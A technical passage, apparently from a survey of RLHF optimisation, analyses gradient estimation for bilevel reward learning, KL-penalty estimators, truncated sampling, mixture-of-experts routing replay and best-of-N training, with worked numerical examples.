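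This exchange requires training only one extra policy, on the reward perturbed by u/λ. Perturbing the reward parameters one at a time would require at least one extra policy per parameter.

### Bias and noise as the penalty grows

A larger λ reduces the bias, but it also multiplies the noise in the difference between the two averages.

| λ, with β = 1 | Estimated slope at φ = 0 | Estimated slope at φ = 1 | Standard error at φ = 0, with 1,000 responses from each policy |
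|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.150 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.2498 | 0.192 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.2500 | 0.196 | 2.2 |
| Exact slope | 0.25 | 0.197 | – |

Zeng and colleagues prove that the gradient's bias is at most proportional to 1/λ. The bias in the estimates shrinks at this rate at φ = 1, and faster at φ = 0 because the two responses are evenly matched.

The standard error is proportional to λ/√n, where n is the number of responses from each policy. At λ = 10, a standard error of 0.05 requires about 20,000 responses from each. If the bias is proportional to 1/λ, the λ that minimizes total error grows as the fourth root of n. Halving the total error then requires 16 times as many responses, compared with four times as many for an unbiased estimator with fixed variance.

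The effect of training errors on the estimated slope also grows with λ. At λ = 10, an error of 0.01 in one policy's probability of A changes the estimate by 0.1. The estimate is still wrong if both policies are equally undertrained. If both start at the reference and stop halfway to their optimal log-odds, the estimate at φ = 0 is 0.125, half the true slope.

A weak KL penalty requires a larger λ, because the quality bonus shifts the log-odds of A by 1/(λβ). With β = 0.1, the exact slope at φ = 0 is 2.5. The penalty method estimates it as 0.5 with λ = 1, 2.31 with λ = 10 and 2.498 with λ = 100.

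### Penalties for reinforcement learning

Zeng and colleagues credit Kwon and colleagues (2023) and Shen and Chen (2023) with introducing this reformulation to avoid second derivatives in bilevel optimisation. The guarantees in those two papers require conditions on the lower-level problem that reinforcement learning generally violates. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) extended the approach to policies and proved that a first-order algorithm converges.

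To differentiate V(φ), they use a generalised Danskin lemma that they attribute to Clarke (1975). The lemma allows several maximisers, as long as the objective has the same gradient in φ at all of them. Clarke's generalised gradient of a maximum is the set of all weighted averages of the gradients at the maximisers. If these gradients are equal, the set contains a single vector and the maximum is differentiable.

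The lemma suits neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same policy. The average reward gradient depends only on the policy, so ties between these settings do not change it. Ties between different policies can still change it, as in the two-response example with β = 0 and φ = 0, where the gradient can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on which optimal policy the program finds.

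Shen and colleagues analyse two penalties. The value penalty is the gap V(φ) − J(π, φ). The Bellman penalty evaluates only the policy's immediate choice in each state, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. The two are identical when a whole response counts as one choice. Keeping the gap below δ requires a λ of order 1/δ with the value penalty, but only of order 1/√δ with the Bellman penalty. These are worst-case requirements; in the example, raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the value gap almost a hundredfold, from 0.11 to 0.00125.

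One of their lemmas understates the λ needed when the algorithm finds only a local solution, because its proof uses an inequality that the paper states with a constant inverted. Correcting it multiplies the required λ by 1/((1 − γ)ρ_min), where γ is the discount factor and ρ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state. With γ = 0.99 and 100 equally likely starting states, λ would have to be 10,000 times larger. For a single prompt and a single choice, the factor is 1.

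The algorithm has nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy on the current reward almost to optimality, and the outer loop then takes one gradient step on φ and the second policy together. The permitted step size shrinks as λ grows, so a large λ slows training even without sampling noise.

Shen and colleagues tested the penalty method on ten random leader-follower games with 100 states. The leader earned more with either penalty than with independent policy gradients, in which each player follows only the direct gradient of its own return. In the paper's largest test, Shen and colleagues learned rewards from simulated preferences on three Atari games. Compared with alternating between reward and policy training, the standard approach, the penalty method reached a similar score on Seaquest with less instability and did better on BeamRider and MsPacman.

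The approach also extends to lower-level problems with two competing players. Shen and colleagues replace the optimality gap with the Nikaido-Isoda function, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to its best response. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

### A single training loop

With nested loops, a developer must choose the accuracy of the inner loop in advance, and running the algorithm longer does not improve it. Zeng and colleagues instead update everything in one loop. Each iteration samples one action from each of the two policies and updates the reward parameters with λ times the difference between the two reward gradients, plus the direct term. It also improves both policies and their value estimates. The reward parameters change most slowly, so the policies have time to adjust to them.

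The lower-level problem has an entropy bonus, whose weight decays during training so that the solution approaches that of the unregularised problem. The schedule is very gradual, with λ growing about eightfold and the entropy weight halving over the first million iterations. If the developer keeps the entropy weight fixed, λ can grow tenfold over the same period.

Removing the regularisation is not always useful. Without it, expected quality in the two-response example is a step function of φ, so every nonzero φ is a stationary point and a guarantee of reaching one is uninformative. RLHF usually keeps its KL penalty as part of the goal, so the result for fixed regularisation is more relevant there.

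Both theorems assume that the policy's Hessian is invertible at every parameter setting, even though the algorithm never computes it. The paper's softmax policies violate this assumption because one logit in each state is redundant, and they still violate it when that logit is fixed. In the example with φ = 0 and an entropy weight of 1, the curvature passes through zero when the policy picks A 82% of the time. Assuming invertibility only near the optimum might be enough when the regularisation is fixed, but the curvature there also vanishes as the entropy weight decays.

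Zeng and colleagues first test their single-loop method on a 10 by 10 grid. The upper level places a goal, and the lower-level agent learns to reach it. The upper-level objective favours goals near the centre, but it gives more weight to policies that move down and right, so the best goal is the bottom-right corner. The method found that corner, and their training curves show it beating a nested-loop version, a finite-difference method, two versions with constant regularisation and "Partial SGD", which uses only the direct term. That term pulls the goal towards the centre, so Partial SGD was bound to fail.

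The second experiment trained a language model to write happy tweets. The reward model and the policy were both small four-layer transformers. The preferences came from a rule-based sentiment analyser that scores text from −1 to 1. The single-loop method produced more positive text than Partial SGD, finite differences and standard RLHF.

Standard RLHF fitted its reward model only to text from the initial model, so its worse performance could come from stale data rather than the missing indirect term. Partial SGD is a better control because it collected new pairs throughout training. Even so, the curves measure sentiment, while the upper-level objective is to predict preferences. The regularisation was also zero from the start, which matches neither theorem.

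### Differentiating through unrolled training steps

Unrolling differentiates through the inner solver's steps, which here are the policy's training updates. If each inner step moves the policy parameters θ by η∇_θJ, then

dθ_{k+1}/dφ = (I + η∇²_θθ J) · dθ_k/dφ + η∇²_θφ J,

where I is the identity matrix. This avoids inverting the Hessian but still uses second derivatives at every step.

A short unroll underestimates the indirect term even when the policy is already optimal. In the two-response example at φ = 0 and β = 1, suppose the policy starts at its optimum, an even split, and takes steps with η = 1. The policy stays there, but its derivative starts at zero and grows with each step. The resulting slope for true quality is 0.06 after one step, 0.19 after five and 0.249 after 20. With β = 0.1, the slope after 20 steps is 0.99, compared with a true value of 2.5, and getting within 1% takes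 about 180 steps.

Random sampling adds another difficulty because, from the second step onwards, the responses come from a policy that already depends on φ. Ordinary automatic differentiation misses this dependence, the same omission that made PARL's printed Hessian wrong. Score-function terms can restore the missing part of the gradient, but they add noise.

Shen and colleagues note that the theory for unrolling assumes a strongly convex lower level, so it does not cover ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared their penalty method with Meta-Gradient on a problem of designing incentives for players in a ten-state game. Meta-Gradient differentiates through the players' learning updates. Both methods brought the players to an approximate equilibrium, but the designer earned more with the penalty method across five random environments.

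If a program differentiates every step correctly, unrolling gives the exact gradient for a policy trained with those steps. A developer may want this if the final policy will also get a short training run from the same starting point.

### Policies with constraints

In one form of safe RLHF, the upper level fits a reward model and a safety-cost model to human judgements. The lower level trains the policy to maximise the learned reward while keeping the learned cost within a limit.

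Constraints can abruptly change the rate at which the optimal policy responds to φ. Suppose a safety rule in the two-response example caps the probability of A at 0.6. With β = 1, the probability rises with φ at a rate of 0.24 just below φ = 0.41, then stops rising when it reaches the cap. At that point the implicit function formula does not give a single derivative.

In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) define the upper-level objective as the expected loss of the policy that a fixed, randomised training algorithm returns, so they do not use the optimal policy. They obtain the gradient of that expectation by changing how the reward and cost models affect training.

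If every reward a lies between −M and M, the randomised binary encoding replaces a with +2M with probability 1/2 + a/(4M), and with −2M otherwise. The average is a, so the rewards used in training are unbiased. Costs are encoded the same way. A run's random signs and samples determine the returned policy, and φ affects only the probabilities of the signs. The score function of a sign B, which is +1 or −1, is B∇a/(2M + Ba). The indirect term is the average of (L − b)S over runs, where L is the returned policy's loss, b is a fixed baseline and S is the sum of all the scores in the run, so the program can compute it without differentiating the training steps.

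For example, let M = 1 and suppose training observes one encoded reward for A and uses it as the policy's log-odds. At φ = 0, the encoded reward is 2 or −2 with equal probability, so the returned policy picks A with probability 0.88 or 0.12. Raising φ by 0.1 raises the chance of the better policy from 0.5 to 0.525, so the slope of expected quality is 0.19. The score-function formula gives the same value and is unbiased for this crude training procedure, but the slope for the optimal policy is 0.25. If training averages 100 encoded rewards instead, the slope is 0.248.

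Longer runs bring the returned policy closer to the optimum, but they also add more scores to the sum. Saxena and Aggarwal use the initial policy's loss as the baseline. With that baseline, the gradient estimate in the illustration at φ = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.3 with 100 encoded rewards and 13 with 10,000, while the slope is only 0.2. Using the average quality of the returned policies instead would keep the standard deviation near 0.3 in this simple case.

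Saxena and Aggarwal assume that for every reward and cost model the upper level might try, some policy satisfies the constraint with a fixed margin. They also assume that every change in the policy's parameters noticeably changes its behaviour, which excludes the redundant parameters common in neural networks. Their guarantee limits the average constraint violation, so an individual training run may exceed the budget by more. The main text contains no experiments.

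### How many samples the guarantees require

Researchers usually compare these methods by the number of samples needed to bring the average squared gradient of the upper-level objective below ε.

| Method | Lower level | Samples, up to logarithms | Increase when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Fixed entropy weight | ε⁻³ | 8 times |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed entropy weight | ε⁻³·⁵ | 11 times |
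| Saxena and Aggarwal | Constrained, approximate policy | ε⁻⁸ | 256 times |
| Zeng and colleagues | Entropy weight decays to zero | ε⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 times |

Shen and colleagues' method needs on the order of λ/ε update steps, assuming nearly exact gradients rather than estimates from samples. Yang and colleagues point out that λ must grow at least as fast as 1/√ε, so the number of steps is at least on the order of ε⁻¹·⁵.

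Yang and colleagues need no penalty because they differentiate the equation that links each state's optimal value to the values of the states that follow. Repeated substitution solves the resulting equation for the derivative without a Hessian, because discounting shrinks the error by a factor of γ with each pass. When the environment's transition probabilities are known, the algorithm can carry its estimates from one reward update to the next, and a fixed number of inner steps per update is enough.

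The rates are upper bounds for different problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods by speed. Saxena and Aggarwal's general count is δ⁻⁶ε⁻², where δ is the policy's accuracy and ε is the upper-level gradient tolerance. It becomes ε⁻⁸ when the two are equal. One factor of δ⁻² accounts for each training run, and the other two arise because longer runs make the upper-level objective less smooth and its gradient estimates noisier. Accepting a less accurate policy therefore greatly reduces the count needed for a precise gradient.

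The bounds also omit constants that depend on the regularisation weight and the size of the problem. The experiments show little about how these constants behave at scale, because the largest language models in any of these papers are Zeng and colleagues' four-layer transformers.

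## Sampled responses treated as fixed data

The program that computes a policy's gradient treats each sampled response as a fixed list of tokens (word pieces). This drops the indirect term. Developers have long restored that term by hand for the reward, but Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that several open-source projects and papers omit it for the KL penalty.

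### The score-function identity

Let f(y, θ) be a quantity that depends on the sampled response y and perhaps on the policy's parameters θ. As for any random draw, the gradient of its average is the sum of a direct and an indirect term,

Σ π(y) · ∇f(y, θ) + Σ f(y, θ) · ∇π(y).

A program can estimate the left sum by averaging ∇f over sampled responses. The right sum is not yet an average, because ∇π(y) is not a probability. But the gradient of log π(y) is ∇π(y)/π(y), so ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y). Substituting this gives the score-function identity:

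∇(average of f) = average of ∇f(y, θ) + average of f(y, θ) · ∇log π(y).

For sampled responses, the direct term is also called the pathwise term, and the indirect term is called the score-function term. Automatic differentiation of an average of f over samples computes only the pathwise term. The same happens when preference pairs are sampled from the policy, and when sampling is rewritten as taking the argmax of logits plus Gumbel noise.

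A reward r(y) does not contain θ, so its pathwise term is zero. A developer who differentiates sampled rewards therefore gets no gradient and soon notices. The usual remedy is REINFORCE, which underlies most reinforcement learning of language models. It differentiates r(y) · log π(y) with r(y) held constant. The gradient of this product is the score-function term, although its value has no meaning.

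If f is 1 for every response, its average never changes, so the identity implies that the average of ∇log π(y) is zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged but can reduce the noise. A common choice for this constant is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

The KL penalty is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which contains θ, so automatic differentiation returns a nonzero gradient for each sample. This makes a missing score-function term much easier to overlook.

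### Three estimators of the KL penalty

Let w = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a response sampled from π. Most programs use one of three estimators that John Schulman described in a blog post:

k1 = −log w, k2 = (log w)²/2, k3 = w − 1 − log w.

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition. The average of w is Σ π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y) = 1, so k3 has the same average as k1. k3 is also never negative and usually less noisy than k1, which explains its popularity. The average of k2 approximates the divergence only when the two policies are similar.

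Since π_ref is fixed, ∇log w = −∇log π and ∇w = −w · ∇log π. Differentiating the estimators for one sample gives

∇k1 = ∇log π, ∇k2 = −log w · ∇log π, ∇k3 = (1 − w) · ∇log π.

The average of ∇k1 is zero, because the average of ∇log π is zero. Differentiating k1 therefore applies no penalty on average and only adds noise.

The gradient of the true divergence follows from the identity with f = k1. The pathwise term is the average of ∇k1, which is zero, so the full gradient is the score-function term, the average of −log w · ∇log π. This equals the average of ∇k2, so differentiating k2 with the samples held fixed gives the correct gradient on average, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence itself.

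For k3, the 1 contributes nothing, which leaves the average of −w · ∇log π. Writing out the average cancels π and gives −Σ π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y). This is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with its two arguments reversed. (Papers disagree on which direction to call "forward" and which "reverse".)

In the two-response example, the correct slope of the divergence in p, the probability of A, is log(p/(1 − p)). The slope from k3 is 0.5/(1 − p) − 0.5/p. At p = 0.6, the correct slope is 0.405 and the k3 slope is 0.417, a difference of 3%. At p = 0.9, the correct slope is 2.20 and the k3 slope is 4.44. The slope from k1 at p = 0.9 is 1.11 for every sampled A and −10 for every sampled B, which average to zero because A is sampled nine times as often as B.

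Tang and Munos show that k3 works as a penalty only by accident, because the entire penalty comes from its w − 1 term, which is there to reduce noise in the estimate. Since this term averages to zero, multiplying it by any number λ leaves the average value of k3 unchanged but multiplies the average gradient by λ.

When the penalty is the only term in the objective, minimizing either direction of the divergence gives π_ref, since each is zero only when π equals π_ref. With a reward, the two directions give different policies. Suppose A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. With β = 1, the policy from the correct penalty picks A 73% of the time, and the policy from k3 picks it 71% of the time. With β = 0.1, the policy from the correct penalty picks B about once in 22,000 draws, but the policy from k3 picks it about once in 21.

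### Experiments close to the reference and far from it

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on synthetic problems with 100 possible responses and four samples per update. They started the policy far from the reference and minimised only the divergence. The divergence rose when they differentiated k1, probably because zero-mean noise made the parameters drift. It fell when they differentiated k3, though more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, the policy trained with k3 converged to the optimum for the reversed divergence.

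Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the reference answer. For a given reward, the runs that differentiated k1 drifted furthest from the reference policy at every β. At β = 0.001, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against divergence. They think this is because the policy stayed close to the reference policy, where the two directions of the divergence are almost equal.

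The estimators behaved differently when the policy started far from its target. Tang and Munos tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, minimising the KL divergence on the smaller model's own responses. The divergence fell steadily with the correct gradient for each token but barely fell with k3.

### The penalty in the reward or in the loss

A developer can add the KL penalty to the loss and differentiate it, which gives only the pathwise term of the penalty's gradient. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt, does this. Early RLHF instead subtracted β times the KL estimate from the reward and held it constant, which gives only the score-function term. For the two-response example at p = 0.9, the slopes of the penalty are as follows.

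| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| k3 | 4.44 | −2.25 | 2.20 |

k1 belongs in the reward because it gives the correct slope, 2.20. Using k3 there gives a slope with the wrong sign, which pushes the policy away from the reference. The policy already picks B less often than the reference does, and k1 corrects this by giving B a bonus of 1.61β. But k3 is never negative, so it penalises both responses. The penalty is 2.39β for B and only 0.14β for A, so training makes the policy pick B even less often.

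Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested all four placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 7,500 mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable at some settings and otherwise gave results similar to training without a penalty. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave better models.

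At β = 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher in relative terms with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss on two mathematics tests, and 19% higher on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%). Shah and colleagues also put each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. In a shorter run with Qwen at β = 0.1, both of these versions also beat k3 in the loss alone.

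Part of this advantage may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its direction. The same β has different effects in the two placements, and Shah and colleagues found that a larger β consistently lowered performance. On a separate code-reasoning task, training with no penalty did best. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal divergence, and saw little difference. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and the reversed divergence during training, but neither explained the gap.

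Putting k1 in the reward can also fail because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are correct, but half have a penalty of 0.01 and half 0.02. After normalisation, their scores are +1 and −1, the same as if half the responses had been correct and half wrong. A smaller β would not help, because the division cancels it.

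In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO with the penalty in the reward collapsed for all three model sizes tested. They prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the normalisation makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √P instead of the success probability P, so reward and penalty no longer simply add. Shah and colleagues, in their main experiments, compared the reward with the mean of the other responses and did not divide by the standard deviation, which may be why putting the penalty in the reward worked there.

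### Repairing k3

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, repair k3 in the loss by multiplying it by π(y)/sg(π(y)), where sg is stop-gradient. This factor always equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log π(y), so the product rule adds the missing score-function term.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a similar correction to train a large open model. During reinforcement learning, the system generates a large batch of responses and makes several updates from it, so the responses come from an older policy, π_old. DeepSeek-AI multiplies k3 by the importance ratio π(y)/π_old(y), which reweights samples from the old policy to represent the current one. The average becomes Σ π(y) · k3, in which every dependence on θ is explicit, so automatic differentiation computes both terms of the gradient.

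In both repairs, the two terms for a single sample add up to −log w · ∇log π, apart from the importance ratio. The factor w cancels, so the repaired k3 has the same gradient as k2 for every sample. This matters for responses that the policy now rarely produces. If the reference is 50 times as likely as the policy to produce a response, the original k3 multiplies ∇log π by −49 and the repaired version multiplies it by −3.9. DeepSeek-AI blames the original's very large weights for noisy updates that degrade the samples and destabilise training.

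### The effect of a token on later penalties

These proofs treat a whole response as one draw. Most programs instead compute a penalty for each token and add up the penalties. This can leave out another part of the gradient, even when each token's own gradient is correct, because an early token affects later penalties by determining the contexts in which the policy picks later tokens.

For example, suppose the policy and the reference both start a two-token response with A half the time. After A, the policy gives two possible second tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the reference gives each 0.5, so their divergence is 0.37. After B, the two agree. Lowering the probability of A would reduce the total divergence at a rate of 0.37 per unit of probability, but the penalty on the first token alone has zero slope with respect to that probability. The full gradient includes this effect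 by multiplying each token's score function by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response.

In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, the full gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level version. Yao and colleagues avoid the collapse by adding the sum of later log-ratios to each token's score after GRPO's normalisation. They measured how often at least one of 16 attempts solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their method reached 64%, compared with 51% for the usual penalty in the loss. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method reached 41% and the usual penalty 47%.

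Zhang and Ba recommend leaving out the later penalties for long reasoning tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO scored 31.2%, and replacing its fixed reference with a slowly moving average of the policy raised this to 34.8%. WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty, scored 10.6%. It also uses a moving reference, so Zhang and Ba attribute its poor result to the penalty. The evidence is divided, and the right choice seems to depend on the task, the model and how the program normalises rewards.

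### The case for k3

Although k3 in the loss is biased, its error is small when the policy is near the reference, and a strong penalty keeps the policy there. Training with it was stable in every setting that Shah and colleagues report, including asynchronous training, in which the responses come from a policy several updates old. When they trained Qwen3-4B asynchronously on an arithmetic puzzle, training was unstable without a penalty, and either k3 in the loss or k1 in the reward prevented the instability.

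Some developers may also prefer the reversed divergence, which preserves variety by heavily penalising a policy for abandoning responses that the reference still gives. When Zhang and Ba compared the two directions on the search task using nearly exact penalties, the reversed divergence scored 42.3% and the usual one 36.4%. Yao and colleagues found that the usual direction did better on mathematics, where they think the reversed divergence kept the policy too random.

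The penalties in Zhang and Ba's comparison also contain a selection step. At each position, the program sums the divergence exactly over the k most likely tokens and estimates the rest from one sampled token. The probabilities of all tokens add to one, so their gradients add to zero, but this is not true of the top k alone. Splitting the sum therefore leaves an unwanted term in the gradient, equal to the gradient of the top k tokens' total probability. Zhang and Ba derive a correction that removes this term.

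They also tried deliberately keeping the extra term, because it moves probability towards less likely tokens. This raised the score for the usual divergence from 36.4% to 42.5%, matching the score for the reversed divergence. An unbiased gradient for the stated objective was less useful here, perhaps because the objective did too little to preserve variety.

### Truncation masks

Many samplers draw from only part of the policy's distribution. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9, the sampler picks the first token with probability 0.67 and never picks the third.

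If the training program ignores the truncation, it assigns the first token a probability of 0.6, so the importance ratio is 0.9 before any update. Reweighting cannot fully correct the mismatch, because no sample contains the third token. DeepSeek-AI therefore stores the mask, the list of kept tokens at each position, and applies it to the policy in training. Both distributions then cover the same tokens, and the ratio starts at 1. DeepSeek-AI found that top-p sampling with stored masks helped keep the model's language consistent during training.

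A stored mask gives the correct gradient for a sampler that always keeps the same tokens, but the real sampler's mask depends on θ. In the two-response example with a threshold of 0.9, the sampler returns A with probability p while p is below 0.9. Once p reaches 0.9, it discards B and always returns A. Average quality jumps from 0.9 to 1 at that point, and the stored-mask gradient does not include the jump.

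The jumps contribute to the slope of the average over prompts, but holding the masks fixed leaves that contribution out. Suppose p varies evenly between 0.85 and 0.95 across prompts, and an update raises it by a small amount h everywhere. With masks fixed, only the half of the prompts below 0.9 improve, so the computed slope is 0.5. But a fraction 10h of the prompts cross the threshold and gain 0.1 each, which adds 1 to the slope, so the true slope is 1.5, three times the computed one.

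Discarded tokens also receive no gradient through their own scores, because those scores do not appear in the rescaled probabilities. A useful token outside the mask can re-enter it only if changes elsewhere in the network raise the token's probability.

### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model makes further discrete choices inside the network. Many of its layers contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the K highest-scoring experts and sums their outputs, weighted by a softmax over their scores. When two experts are nearly tied for the last of the K places, a rounding error can change which one runs.

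This causes trouble because developers usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in both programs on the same responses to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens took a different route in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a model without experts.

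Rollout routing replay records the experts selected during generation and uses them again in training. Training still computes the experts' weights from the current router scores, so the router can learn how to weight them. Replay halved the divergence to 0.00075 and slowed training by about 3%. The table gives each run's best average score on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Updates per batch | GRPO | GRPO with replay |
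|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | 48.8, collapsed at step 120 | 68.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 62.2, collapsed at step 60 | 71.8 |
| Base | 1 | 61.7, collapsed at step 105 | 70.7 |

None of the runs with replay collapsed within the 180 training steps. Importance weighting without replay also helped, but on the fine-tuned model with one update per batch it reached only 66.2 and still collapsed. DeepSeek-AI has used the same approach since an early 2025 version of its V3 model and calls it crucial for stability.

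*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation for the benefit of replay. It treats the usual token-by-token objective as a first-order approximation to the expected reward of whole responses. The approximation is accurate only while the policy in training stays close to the one that generated the responses, and replay removes one source of divergence between them.

Replay does not add a gradient for the selection itself. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the gradient under replay and notes that standard routing also treats the selected experts as fixed, so the paper's formulas do not hold at the points where the selection changes. For example, suppose K = 2, three experts have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.49, and their outputs are 0, 0 and 1. The layer's output and its gradient with respect to every router score are both 0. Raising the third score by 0.02 would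 replace the second expert with the third and raise the output to 0.38. With K = 1, the selected expert's weight is always 1, so the router gets no gradient from the layer's output.

Replay also introduces an error absent from ordinary training. After several updates, the current router might choose other experts, but training still uses the recorded ones. The gradient is then computed for a network that the current policy would no longer run. *PR2* (2026) addresses this by using a small predictor to estimate which experts the router will select after the next few updates. Training replays the predicted route and holds it fixed, which keeps the importance ratios stable. In experiments on several mixture-of-experts models, this method tracked the router more closely and improved reasoning accuracy.

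*Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses replay for exploration instead. It deliberately sends some tokens through alternative experts during generation, then replays those routes in training so that the same experts receive the update. If the exploration is random and its probabilities depend on the router's parameters, the routes are sampled, as the response is. Treating the routes as fixed then omits their score-function term, just as differentiating k1 omits the term for the response.

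## Best-of-N selection and the generator's gradient

Suppose a developer uses best-of-N selection with a fixed scorer and trains only the policy. The selection step has no trainable parameters, but the policy's parameters θ affect which candidates are available. The winner's distribution therefore depends on θ differently than a single response's distribution does. A program that treats the winner as an ordinary sample from the policy computes the wrong gradient.

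### The distribution of the winner

Suppose that all responses have different scores, and let L(y) be the probability that a single draw from the policy scores lower than y. All N draws score no higher than y with probability (L(y) + π(y))^N, and all of them score strictly lower with probability L(y)^N. The winner is y in the first case but not in the second, so y wins with probability

W(y) = (L(y) + π(y))^N − L(y)^N.

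*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) starts from this formula. If every individual response is rare, W(y) is approximately N · π(y) · L(y)^(N−1), because one of the N draws has to be y and the other N − 1 have to score lower. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives the same form for continuous scores.

Both π(y) and L(y) depend on θ, so the gradient has two parts:

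∇W = N(L + π)^(N−1) · ∇π + N[(L + π)^(N−1) − L^(N−1)] · ∇L.

The first part makes y more likely to be selected by having the policy generate it more often, and the second does so by making the other samples less likely to outscore it.

In the two-response example, if the scorer ranks A above B and the policy samples A with probability p, then L(A) = 1 − p, so best-of-N returns A with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The derivative of this probability with respect to p is N(1 − p)^(N−1). With p = 0.2 and N = 4, the probability is 0.5904 and the derivative is 2.048.

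### Reinforcing only the winner

Applying REINFORCE only to the best-of-N winner, weighted by its quality, gives a biased gradient estimate. In the example, the derivative of log π with respect to p is 1/0.2 = 5 for A and −1/0.8 = −1.25 for B. The winner's quality is 1 if it is A and 0 if it is B. A wins with probability 0.5904, so the average update is 0.5904 × 5 = 2.952, which is 44% larger than the true gradient.

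Subtracting the winner's average quality, 0.5904, as a baseline changes the gradient estimate to 1.511, which is 26% too small. In ordinary REINFORCE, a constant baseline doesn't change the average update because the score function averages to zero over the policy's samples. Over winners, the score function averages 0.5904 × 5 − 0.4096 × 1.25 = 2.44, so the average update depends on the baseline, which means part of the gradient is missing.

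The missing part belongs to the losers. The policy made N draws, so the score-function identity requires all of them:

∇(average quality of the winner) = average of u(winner) · Σ ∇log π(yᵢ), summed over all N candidates,

where u is quality. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, trace the version for the highest reward to earlier work by Koyamada and colleagues (2023). In the example the winner contributes 2.952 and the three losers −0.904, which adds up to 2.048. With the baseline, the winner contributes 1.511 and the losers 0.537, and the total is again 2.048.

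When responses are graded only as right or wrong, an update that uses only the winning response points in the right direction for each prompt but weights the prompts incorrectly.

| Chance that one response is correct | Best-of-4 succeeds | True slope | Winner only, no baseline | Winner only, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.078 | 3.765 | 3.882 | 3.653 |
| 0.2 | 0.590 | 2.048 | 2.952 | 1.511 |
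| 0.5 | 0.938 | 0.500 | 1.875 | 0.234 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | 0.004 | 1.111 | 0.001 |

The shortcut is nearly correct for very hard prompts, where a winning sample is usually the only successful one. Without a baseline, much of its gradient comes from prompts that best-of-4 already solves.

With partial credit, the winner-only update can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose three responses have qualities of 1, 0.4 and 0, the scorer ranks them correctly, and the policy picks them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Producing the middle response more often would improve best-of-4, because that response usually beats the rest of the batch, and the true slope with respect to its logit is 0.048. The winner-only update with a baseline gives −0.010, because 0.4 is slightly below the average quality of a winner.

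### Inference-aware fine-tuning

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained policies for use with best-of-N. They replace the winner's distribution with an approximation,

W(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(λ_N · Q(y)),

where Q(y) is the win rate, the probability that y scores at least as high as a fresh response from the policy. The number λ_N grows with N and makes the approximation as far from the policy, in KL divergence, as the true winner's distribution is. For N = 4 it is about 4.92.

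The approximation is good when scores are continuous. The winner of best-of-4 then beats 80% of the policy's responses on average, and the approximation gives 80.4%. The approximation is poor when a few responses share all the probability. In the two-response example with p = 0.2, best-of-4 returns A 59% of the time, but the approximation gives 40%.

Since Q depends on the policy, differentiating the approximation gives two terms. One is the winner-only update with a baseline b. The other is

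λ_N · average of (R(y) − b) · 1[y′ scores no higher than y] · ∇log π(y′),

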